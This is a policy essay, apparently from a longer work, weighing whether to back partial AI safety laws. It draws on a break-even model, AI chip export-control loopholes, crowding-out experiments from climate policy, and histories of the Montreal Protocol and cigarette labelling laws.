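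| It does very little and bars a fuller one | 0.2 | 3 | 0% | 3% |
| The later period matters half as much as the present | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 76% |
| The later period matters half as much, and the partial law does very little | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 26% |

A law that bars stronger rules can still be worth supporting if it does substantial good and the fuller law is unlikely anyway. In the second row, someone who gives the fuller law a 15 per cent chance should accept the partial law, even though it rules out the fuller one. But if such a law does very little good, even a 3 per cent chance of the fuller law justifies holding out for it.

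The third row shows a weak law that leaves stronger rules possible. It does a tenth as much good as the partial law in the starting example, so supporters lose little by giving it up. Even so, they should hold out only if they think passing it would cut the fuller law's chances from a little over 22 per cent to 20 per cent.

Supporters should not count the same benefit twice. If another company reads an incident report and fixes a similar fault, that immediate benefit belongs in *b*. If legislators pass a stricter law because of the report, that benefit belongs in *p1*. Most of the value of a new agency's expertise also belongs in *p1*, as does any loss of public demand for regulation.

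The calculation also treats *p0* as fixed, although a group that refuses to support a bill may be able to bargain for a better one. And it assumes the group's choice decides whether the partial law passes. Usually a group only shifts the odds slightly, but this shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which side the group should take.

It does affect how much effort the group should spend. Suppose *p0* and *p1* are both 20 per cent and the other numbers are as in the starting example. Passing the partial law is then worth 6.8 more than holding out, so a campaign that raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points is worth 0.34. If the same staff could work on the fuller law instead, they would do as much good by raising that law's later chance of passing by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on whether the partial law passes without them. A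 group could therefore reasonably endorse the partial law and campaign for the fuller one.

### What short timelines change

Many people in AI safety expect systems far more capable than today's within a few years. Salib used this as a reason to accept the RAISE Act. He noted that large language models had gone from "useless curiosities to elite computer programmers" in four years, and he thought four years was too long to wait for a better law. In the calculation, he was arguing that *L* is small, because a fuller law would do little good if it passed after the worst danger had arrived. Reducing *L* from 3 to 0.5 raises the break-even point from 43 to 76 per cent. If *L* is below about 0.31, holding out is the worse choice even if the fuller law is certain to pass.

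But *L* can be large even when timelines are short. If the most dangerous systems arrive in four years and a fuller law could pass in two, most of the danger falls in the later period, so *L* is large. This strengthens the case for holding out only slightly. Raising *L* from 3 to 10 lowers the break-even point only from 43 to 38 per cent, because the partial law also keeps doing good in the later period.

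Short timelines can also reduce *b*. A duty to publish a safety plan may help somewhat with today's models, but it won't stop a company from building a system that nobody can control. Duties that start late also lose value. Illinois doesn't require audits until 2028, so someone who expects the critical period to be 2027 should give those audits almost no weight. If a partial law does nothing in the first period and the other numbers stay the same as in the starting example, the break-even point falls from 43 to 36 per cent.

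These effects oppose each other, which is why people who agree that time is short can disagree about weak laws. Someone who thinks a disclosure law would prevent some disasters should accept it quickly. Someone who thinks it would prevent almost none should care mainly about how it affects *p1*, because when *b* is close to zero, the break-even point is close to *p1* whatever *L* is.

### Displacement and the rental of AI chips

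The value of *b* is easy to overestimate. A supporter may count all the harmful activity that a law stops and forget that some of it will continue in a form the law doesn't cover. This is displacement. If a law stops an amount of harm *g*, a share *d* of the activity moves elsewhere, and the moved activity is *h* times as harmful as before, then:

*b* = *g*(1 − *d* × *h*)

If a law would stop 2 units of harm but 90 per cent of the activity moves and remains just as harmful, *b* is only 0.2. That is the difference between the first and third rows of the table. If the activity becomes more harmful when it moves, for example because nobody can monitor it there, *b* can be negative.

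American limits on exports of AI chips have had this problem. Since 2022, the United States has tried to stop Chinese companies from getting the most advanced chips, which could train AI models with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened the limits with a rule that took effect in November 2023. Exporters then needed a licence to send these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

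The 2023 rule did not expressly cover renting chips. A Chinese company couldn't buy them but could apparently pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its programs on them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* explains that the rules mainly governed where the hardware went, not who used its computing power.

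Demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in Southeast Asia, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. After Washington tightened the limits again in April 2025, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, moved some of their model training to the region, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

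By early 2026, ByteDance was planning to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, at a hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The United States barred exports of these chips to China, but Nvidia said the rules allowed such data centres "by design".

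The limits still achieved something. A company that rents chips abroad can lose access to them if the rules change, and it can't easily hand them over to the Chinese military. Some of the offshore computing might also have existed without any limits, since ByteDance earned about a quarter of its revenue outside China and wanted capacity for those customers. Other companies got around the rules in different ways. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, stockpiled chips before the bans and reportedly used smuggled ones later. These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources and don't show what share of the restricted activity moved offshore, but they are enough to show that counting only the chips that no longer went to China would have considerably overestimated the benefit.

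In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have restricted overseas rental. The Trump administration abandoned it that year before its main limits took effect. In November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive increased concern about overseas data centres, BIS issued an interim rule to close the gap.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review calculates that the limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was therefore more than 100 times the limit. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote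 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exporters must also find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre refuses to tell them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation.

BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If so, part of the gap came from weak enforcement and unclear guidance rather than the rule's text. The effect was much the same, because Nvidia and its customers acted for three years as though rental was lawful.

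The new rule is still partial because it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips there. It also allows rentals below the limit, and it exempts systems that only recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports those systems. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear legal authority for all of the rule, since the bureau had asked Congress to pass a law on remote access and Congress had not done so.

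Laws on frontier models could cause similar displacement. If a law restricted the release of dangerous models but not their use inside the company, a developer might keep its most dangerous model private and use it internally. Supporters can check for this before a bill passes by asking what a company's cheapest way to continue the restricted activity would be. If that is a cheap, lawful substitute that is just as dangerous, *b* is probably close to zero.

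### The general theory of second best

A partial law can also do harm when no activity moves elsewhere. In their 1956 paper "The General Theory of Second Best", the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one fault in an economy can't be corrected, correcting another may make things worse. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes. It keeps prices high by producing less than competing companies would, which also limits its pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about pollution, output and pollution both rise, and the public may be worse off overall.

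Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that supporters can't assume a law is an improvement just because it fixes one of several problems, though it doesn't mean that partial reforms usually fail. Supporters have to look at how the problems affect each other. If two harmful practices are unrelated, restricting one still helps.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reports an effect of this kind in a mathematical model of the AI industry. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

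Suppose the two companies share revenue equally, face the same costs, and have no safety rules to follow. With the simplest values for costs and revenue, the first company brings the product to a safety level of 0.25 and the second raises it to 0.5. Now suppose the government requires the second company to reach at least 0.4, which is below the level the product already reaches. The first company knows that the second must now reach 0.4 anyway, so it spends nothing on safety. The second company does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The first company's profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the second company's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04.

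A very low standard has no effect in this example, because the first company would lose too much revenue if it let safety fall that far. A standard of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety either. The harm comes from standards a little below what the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues proved that a harmful standard of this kind exists however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

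The proposed remedy is to regulate both companies. If the first must reach 0.5 and the second must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise to 0.25. Each company would have gained from a deal to invest more, but neither could trust the other to keep it, and the law solves that problem. So a standard for the second company that is harmful alone can be useful when the first company is regulated too.

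This theoretical result depends on assumptions that may not hold. The model assumes that customers can recognise a safer product and will pay for it, that companies always obey the standard, and that work by the second company can fully replace work by the first. The last assumption seems doubtful for catastrophic risks, because a hospital that adapts an AI model can do little about the theft of the original.

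The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place duties on the original developer, so they don't create the incentive that causes the harm in this model. In a numerical example with three industries, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the original developer made the products slightly safer in all three. Their warning applies more directly to proposals that would regulate only the uses of AI, such as lending or medical advice, and not the developers of the underlying models.

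## Do weak measures reduce support for stronger ones?

A partial law could make a fuller one less likely to pass if people hear that something is being done about the problem and stop asking for more, an effect called crowding out. But it might also make people more willing to accept the fuller law.

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on environmental issues, such as carbon taxes and overfishing. They tell some participants about a weak measure and then ask whether those participants support a strong one. In many of these experiments, support for the strong measure fell, sometimes by about 20 percentage points. Applying results from environmental policy to AI takes some guesswork.

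### Voluntary programmes by companies

Companies sometimes restrain themselves a little, hoping to avoid stricter rules. To find out whether this works, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked Americans about six possible environmental rules, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna. Respondents gave their opinion of a rule, imagined that companies had voluntarily taken some steps, and then gave their opinion again.

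The imagined programmes differed in how much companies promised and how many joined. In a "deep" tuna programme, companies stopped fishing in 40 per cent of the waters where tuna live, and in a "shallow" one they stopped in 20 per cent. All companies joined a "broad" programme, and half joined a "narrow" one. In the programmes for genetically modified food, companies promised to label their products, and the shallow version differed from the deep one only in starting six years later.

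*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives results for two groups of environmental activists: 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate change petition. The table shows how much each programme changed their support for government rules, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person answered questions about three of the six rules, and the ranges cover the averages for the first, second and third rule they saw.

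| Imagined programme | Audubon group | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies join, large promise | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| All companies join, small promise | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half join, large promise | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half join, small promise | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

The number of companies that made a promise affected support for regulation much more than the size of the promise. Across all the issues, small promises by every company reduced support several times as much as large promises by half of them. This is surprising, because a large promise from half an industry can do more good than a small promise from all of it. In the question about wind turbines, for example, the deep programme cut bird deaths by 60 per cent and the shallow one by 25 per cent. If half the industry adopted the deep programme, total bird deaths would fall by about 30 per cent, which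 is more than if every company adopted the shallow one.

One possible reason is that when some companies refuse to join, they remind people why a law is needed. Once every company has promised something, none is obviously behaving worse than the rest, even if each has promised very little.

However, part of the difference came from the order of the questions. People who had just read about a programme that every company joined were unimpressed by one that only half of companies joined. When the Audubon group read about the programme with half of companies first, it reduced their support by 3 to 6 points. So a programme with partial participation can still reduce support somewhat when people have nothing better to compare it with.

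Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes also reduced demand for regulation among the general public and government officials. The officials' answers matter most for legislation, but fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the survey. Of the officials who completed it, more than three-quarters worked in local government and only about 140 at the federal level.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a similar effect on public pressure for rules on how companies behave in other countries. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which six AI and chip companies signed, could also reduce demand for AI laws.

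A law such as California's SB 53 partly resembles a broad, shallow programme because it covers every large frontier developer and requires fairly little of each. It might therefore be unusually good at reducing demand for stronger rules. But a law differs from a promise in ways that these experiments did not test. The state can enforce it, companies can't withdraw from it, and legislators can add to it later.

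### A mild policy and a carbon tax

Six experiments published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019 come closer to the choice between a partial law and a fuller one, because both measures in them were government policies. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities used a carbon tax of $40 a ton as the strong measure. The weak one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without restricting them. It would have legally required electricity companies to put customers on a green energy plan, but any customer could leave it.

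In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined they were policymakers. Some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, and 70.3 per cent of them chose the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

When the researchers repeated this with 800 people, support for the tax fell by less, from 72 to 63 per cent. In a version that stressed how much the tax would raise prices, support fell from 46 to 38 per cent. Neither drop was statistically significant, so the first result may have overstated the effect.

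The next experiment tested whether people dislike adopting two policies at once. Offering the green energy nudge reduced support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent, but offering a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44 per cent. A weak measure therefore seems to reduce support for a strong one only if people think both deal with the same problem. If the same is true of AI, a weak law on catastrophic risk could reduce support for a strong one more than a law on deepfakes would. That would depend on whether voters see catastrophic risk and deepfakes as separate problems or just as "AI regulation".

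Support for the tax also depended on the order in which people considered the policies. When participants decided on the tax first, 61 per cent supported it, compared with 43 per cent when they decided on the nudge first. The pattern was much the same for a retirement nudge and an increase in social security contributions. Deciding on the strong policy first did not reduce support for the weak one.

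Training in public policy did little to stop the nudge from reducing support for the carbon tax. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had worked in policy-related jobs, 76 per cent of those who considered the tax first supported it, compared with 59 per cent of those who considered the nudge first.

The researchers attribute this effect to people's hope for a painless solution. Participants rated the tax as more painful than the nudge and thought the nudge was at least about as effective, although the tax would reduce emissions much more. People who want to solve a problem painlessly may be tempted to exaggerate what a less painful policy can do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew that the tax was more effective.

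In the last experiment, the researchers tried to correct the belief. As before, support for the tax was lower when people considered the nudge first, at 60 per cent compared with 70 per cent, although the drop was again a little too small to rule out chance. They explained to another group, before the decision, that the nudge would do little because most emissions come from other sources. Support in that group was 72 per cent, so the drop disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes.

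Explaining how little the nudge would achieve barely reduced support for it. Support was 79 per cent among people who heard the explanation and 82 per cent among those who did not, a difference well within the range of chance. This experiment suggests that advocates of a partial AI law may be able to discuss its gaps without losing much support for it.

Crowding out may also be weaker for AI laws than for carbon taxes if it happens because people want to avoid the burden of the stronger measure. A carbon tax raises most people's bills, whereas the duties in laws like SB 53 fall on a few large companies. But some voters and legislators think strict AI rules would slow the economy or help China, and they might see a weak law as a way to avoid those harms.

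### The feeling of having done enough

People may also lose interest in government action because they feel that enough has already been done. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Political scientist Seth Werfel later surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan about a tax increase on carbon emissions. Half of them first ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken, and this half were about 13 per cent less likely to support the tax increase (Kubota 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*).

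Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes a study in which some participants completed a checklist of their own energy-saving actions, while others read a description of the energy-saving campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it. This comparison helps show that thinking about their own actions, rather than just hearing about the campaign, changed people's answers.

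Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. This fits the idea that people oppose further measures when they think they have made progress. It is weaker evidence than the main comparison, though, because people who save a lot of energy may differ from others in many ways. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves caused people's opposition, but Kubota reports that the results were inconclusive.

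A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect on support for the tax. This suggests that a step has to feel like real progress before it reduces support for stronger measures. Similarly, large promises in voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation more than small ones did. If this pattern holds for AI, an obviously trivial law might barely reduce support for a fuller one, while a law that seemed much stronger than it was could reduce it a lot. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning of a false sense of security.

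Later studies of people's own behaviour disagree. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found crowding out among owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of the 1,846 respondents read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, which made them less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that the effect was more likely for climate policy than for biodiversity policy. This again suggests that crowding out occurs only when the weak and strong measures address the same problem.

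*Moderating spillover*, however, found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry. This is another reason to expect less crowding out from laws whose costs fall on AI companies.

### The foot-in-the-door effect

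Advocates of gradual reform often expect a small step to make the next one easier. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect when it happens to an individual. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a visitor ask Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in front of their homes. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those whom someone else had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

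The usual explanation is that people learn about themselves from what they do. A householder who agrees to the small sign may start to think of herself as someone who supports road safety, so refusing the large one would feel inconsistent.

Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined the results of the first fifteen years or so of experiments and found a real but small effect, much weaker than in the sign experiment. In nearly half of the studies, the small request made no difference or made people less likely to agree to the large one. The sign experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much support a first AI law would create for a second.

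It is also uncertain who in politics would feel the effect. A legislator who takes the small step of voting for a disclosure law might come to see herself as someone who regulates AI, but this explanation doesn't apply to a voter who only reads about the law. If the effect exists here at all, it should be strongest among legislators and campaigners, whom most surveys of the public leave out.

Werfel's respondents had taken small steps too, but reminding them of this reduced their support for a tax. The results may differ because of who had to act next. In the sign experiment, the same person received both requests. In Japan, households had already acted and the government was proposing to do more, so people could feel they had done their share. With AI laws, a legislature takes both steps, which is closer to the sign experiment. But the legislature can also say it has already dealt with the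 problem, as Werfel's respondents did.

### What happened after a real climate law

Almost all of this evidence comes from asking people what they support shortly after they read about a weak measure. *Experiencing Carbon Pricing* (Carattini, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) instead studied voters in Washington State, who had lived under a real climate law. The state rejected carbon tax proposals in 2016 and 2018. It later adopted a system that limits total emissions, makes companies hold permits for them and spends the revenue on environmental projects.

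Carattini and colleagues used voting records from small areas of the state and found that opposition to carbon pricing turned into support after voters had experienced it. Support rose in both conservative and liberal areas. However, a separate survey found that people had come to like the policy they had experienced, but their support for carbon pricing in general and for other climate policies did not change.

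This is evidence against both theories, at least for one law in one state. The law made people neither less willing to support other climate policies, as crowding out would predict, nor more willing, but it did gain defenders of its own. That could matter for AI, since Colorado replaced its AI law before the main duties had protected anyone. An advocate might reasonably hope that a partial law will become harder to repeal once people have lived with it, but shouldn't count on it to help pass the next one.

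Political campaigns can also change support for a strong measure, whether or not a weak one came first. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor) estimates that the campaigns over Washington's two failed carbon tax proposals reduced support by 20 percentage points, about as much as the biggest drop in the carbon tax experiments. A well-funded campaign against a fuller AI law could therefore reduce support as much as any crowding out.

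Effects on public support can also fade. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, tested videos about climate policy in an experiment with 2,688 Americans. The videos increased support for a carbon tax at first, but the increase disappeared over several months. Crowding out might fade in the same way, especially if the public forgets that the weak law exists. Legislators are probably slower to forget it, because an opponent of a new bill can always point to the existing law.

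### How much crowding out would matter

The two-period calculation in the previous section helps show whether effects of this size should change anyone's decision. In its starting example, holding out was better only if the chance of getting the fuller law without the partial one was above 43 per cent. For a partial law that did only a tenth as much good, the break-even chance was about 22 per cent.

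Suppose a law's chance of passing falls in the same proportion as its public support. In the carbon tax experiments, the smallest proportional drop in support was from 72 to 63 per cent, and the largest was from 45 to 26 per cent. If the fuller AI law has a 20 per cent chance of passing after the partial one, drops of this size imply that its chance would have been about 23 to 35 per cent without the partial law.

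All of these figures are between 22 and 43 per cent. On this assumption, crowding out would not justify rejecting a partial law that did substantial good, but it could justify rejecting one that did almost none. The second conclusion is less certain, because the smallest drop is only just above the break-even point and could have been due to chance.

Public support is only a crude guide to whether a law will pass. As Anderson and colleagues point out, surveys show that most Americans support a carbon tax, yet the country has never adopted one. A fall in public support might make no difference to a bill that legislators were never going to pass, but it might keep a bill that was one or two votes short from passing. None of these experiments follows legislatures for years after they pass weak laws, which would give better evidence.

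### Stating a law's limits when endorsing it

The carbon tax experiments suggest an easy precaution. A group that endorses a partial law can say in the same statement how little the law does about the main danger. For a law like SB 53, it could say that developers will have to publish and follow their safety plans, but that nobody outside the company has to check the plans and no official can stop a dangerous release. This is more informative than calling the law "a good first step", which might leave readers thinking the next step is optional.

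Describing the law as part of a larger plan may also help. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small environmental actions as steps toward the higher goal of limiting climate change. A group could similarly present published safety plans as something an auditor will later need, so that arguing for the partial law also supports the case for audits.

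There is some evidence that criticizing weak measures won't be enough to build strong support for new laws. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,112 Swiss citizens. Some read about the voluntary environmental efforts of retailers or car importers. Others read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing, or exaggerating what the companies did for the environment. The accusation lowered people's opinion of these efforts but increased their support for new laws only modestly.

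That result seems to conflict with the carbon tax experiment, where learning that the weak policy did little restored support for the strong one. One difference is that the Americans received neutral facts just before choosing between two specific policies, while the Swiss read an attack on companies' motives. Many of the Swiss may also have already had firm opinions, since plastic waste and car emissions were widely debated there. Kolcava concluded that organised petitions and campaigns bring about regulation more reliably than a general shift in public opinion does.

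A group that endorses a partial AI law should therefore name the stronger measure it wants next. If it tells people only that SB 53 is weak, they may just become cynical about the law. Pointing out that SB 53 lacks the independent audit requirement Illinois now has gives them something to ask for. The group will also need to repeat the point, since most people will never read the original statement and those who do may forget it within months.

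Where the statement appears also matters, because a legislator who reads only the bill analysis may never learn that a listed supporter thought the law inadequate. The bill's sponsors are unlikely to tell her, because they will want to present the bill as a major achievement. A group that wants legislators to know the law's limits will have to tell them directly, preferably before they vote and again when a stronger bill is introduced.

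## Have partial laws in other fields led to fuller ones?

Governments passed partial laws on ozone-destroying gases, cigarettes, nuclear tests and landmines, and later adopted a stricter law in each field. The wait ranged from 19 months to 33 years, and one of the stricter laws has still not come into force. This historical record is harder to interpret than an experiment.

### How one law affects the politics of the next

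Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the ways a law changes the politics of later laws. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause*, an influential 1993 article, describes two mechanisms. Laws give people resources and incentives, as when a pension gives retired people an income and a reason to defend it. Laws also give people information and cues about how to see a problem. For example, smokers learn from a health warning on a cigarette packet that the government considers smoking dangerous.

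Feedback can also make the next law harder to pass, if the first one provokes its opponents to organise or satisfies the public. In the political scientist Christopher Wlezien's "thermostat" model, voters who see the government doing more about a problem want less additional action, which is close to crowding out. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of public opinion on the 2010 US health insurance law, Jacobs and Mettler argue that feedback effects don't always occur and that other forces can offset them.

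Climate researchers have tried to turn this theory into advice. Their approach, called policy sequencing, is to choose an early measure partly because it will remove obstacles to later ones. In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues developed the idea from the experience of Germany and California. Their working paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), lists four obstacles to strict climate policy: high costs, opposition from organised interests, government agencies without enough expertise, and the fear that other countries will benefit without doing their share.

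Germany's support for renewable energy reduced several of these obstacles. A 2000 law guaranteed fixed prices for renewable electricity, which gave makers of solar panels a protected market while their product was still very expensive. Their costs fell as they gained experience. The manufacturers and their investors began to lobby for the policy, and the environment ministry's staff gained technical knowledge that they used in later laws. Around 2000, both Germany and California aimed to get 20 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2020. By about 2010, Germany had raised its target to 30 per cent and California to 33 per cent.

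Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) recommends that a government's first climate policies should generally focus on building up supporters, because strict policies threaten powerful industries and at first have no strong interest groups behind them. In California, green businesses helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's climate rules.

However, people who benefit from a partial law may defend it and oppose a fuller one. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that German renewable energy companies resisted a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced their subsidies. They call this a "bad lock-in". Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, also warn of lock-in, and of companies collecting more public money than they need. Similarly, Washington State's carbon pricing law won supporters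 for itself but not for other climate policies.

Sequencing suggests that who gains from a partial AI law may affect whether a fuller one follows. An audit requirement like Illinois's creates paying work for auditors, who then have a reason to defend audits and ask for more of them. They might also resist a licensing system that would replace them. A law that only makes companies publish a document creates few such supporters, although it gives researchers and journalists material to use.

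People can easily mistake an early law for the cause of a later one that merely followed it. Pahle and colleagues propose that a historian who claims an early law helped should have to show that there was an obstacle, explain exactly how the law lowered it, and show that a stricter law passed as a result. They concede that this is very hard in practice.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol comes closest to passing that test. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

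An earlier partial law had worked less well. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 but left their other uses lawful. Spray cans were the use people knew best, and public interest in the ozone layer faded after the ban. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980 but did not adopt them. Around the same time, DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped its research on substitutes. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

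In 1985, governments agreed a framework treaty on the ozone layer that did not require any cuts. The protocol they added two years later was stronger but still partial. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required countries to hold their use of the listed CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. They only had to freeze their use of halons, a related group of gases found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used very little of these gases could delay every step by ten years. American negotiators had proposed cuts of up to 95 per cent.

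The treaty made these limits unusually easy to tighten. Expert panels had to report before a review in 1990 and before further reviews at least every four years. If governments couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could lower the limits for gases already listed, as long as its members accounted for at least half of total consumption. The new limits bound every party, including those that voted against them. Any country could also adopt stricter rules of its own.

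The review could also have weakened the treaty, because a larger majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, could have cancelled the final cut to 50 per cent. Instead, governments agreed in London in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000. The revised text, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, scheduled another review for 1992 with the aim of going faster. That year, in Copenhagen, governments brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. CFCs, which the 1987 text would have allowed at half their old level indefinitely, were therefore almost entirely banned in rich countries within nine years.

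Historians give the Montreal Protocol's design much of the credit for its later strengthening. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that negotiators had deliberately made the treaty flexible so that governments could respond to new evidence. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) emphasises the expert panels, on which industry engineers worked out how quickly companies could replace CFCs. The cuts also gave chemical companies a reason to invest in substitutes by assuring them of customers. Economist Scott Barrett pointed to the limits on trade with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive.

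Scientific evidence may have mattered just as much. In March 1988, before the protocol came into force, a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Given this evidence, governments might have agreed a ban by 1990 even if they had signed nothing in 1987. But they would have had to start negotiations from the beginning, without the meeting date, advisory panel and decision-making rule that the protocol had already established.

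The treaty also moved some of the harm elsewhere. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to limit these until 2016, when they amended the protocol again.

### Cigarette warning labels

In January 1964, the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, responded with a rule requiring every cigarette packet and advertisement to warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Several states also began writing their own rules.

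Congress intervened before the FTC could enforce its rule. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a milder statement on packets, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It also barred federal agencies and the states from requiring any other warning on packets, or any warning in advertisements. The bar on advertising warnings was due to expire in July 1969. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Act "effectively adopted half" of the FTC's rule in *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims* (1992), a Supreme Court opinion. Health groups denounced the bill for not going far enough, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*.

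The health groups had a strong argument for holding out because the alternative was better than the bill. If Congress had done nothing, the FTC's rule would have applied to both packets and advertisements, unless a court struck it down. In the two-period calculation above, *b* may have been negative.

A stricter law followed within a few years, probably more because the 1965 Act had an expiry date than because it required a warning label. As July 1969 approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television, and state authorities prepared their own rules. Tobacco companies could no longer count on the status quo if Congress failed to act. Congress then strengthened the label to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned broadcast commercials from 1971. The FTC extended the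 warning to printed advertisements in 1972, seven years later than it had planned.

The new law also replaced the temporary bar on state advertising rules with a broader one that had no expiry date, and it indirectly ended most anti-smoking commercials. Since 1967, the FCC had required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to give free airtime to health messages, and after the ban they no longer had to. Cigarette consumption per person, which had fallen from 1968 to 1970, rose for the next few years.

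The broader bar affected smokers who sued for damages. Rose Cipollone, who started smoking in 1942, died of lung cancer in 1984. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because the cigarette maker Liggett had broken promises it made about its products before 1966. The Supreme Court then decided that the 1965 Act had not blocked damages claims under state law. But Stevens and three other justices read the 1969 law as blocking claims that a company's later advertising should have contained stronger warnings, which made a label meant to inform smokers part of the companies' legal defence.

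Many practices remained lawful for decades. As of 2000, the federal government did not require companies to report the nicotine content of each brand of cigarettes, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Regulatory Efforts*, and several consumer safety laws explicitly exempted tobacco. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried to restrict sales and marketing to young people in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that the agency had no authority to do this. One of the Court's reasons was that Congress had passed its own tobacco laws, including the labelling Act, and had chosen not to give the FDA this power. Congress gave the FDA the power in 2009, 44 years after the labelling Act.

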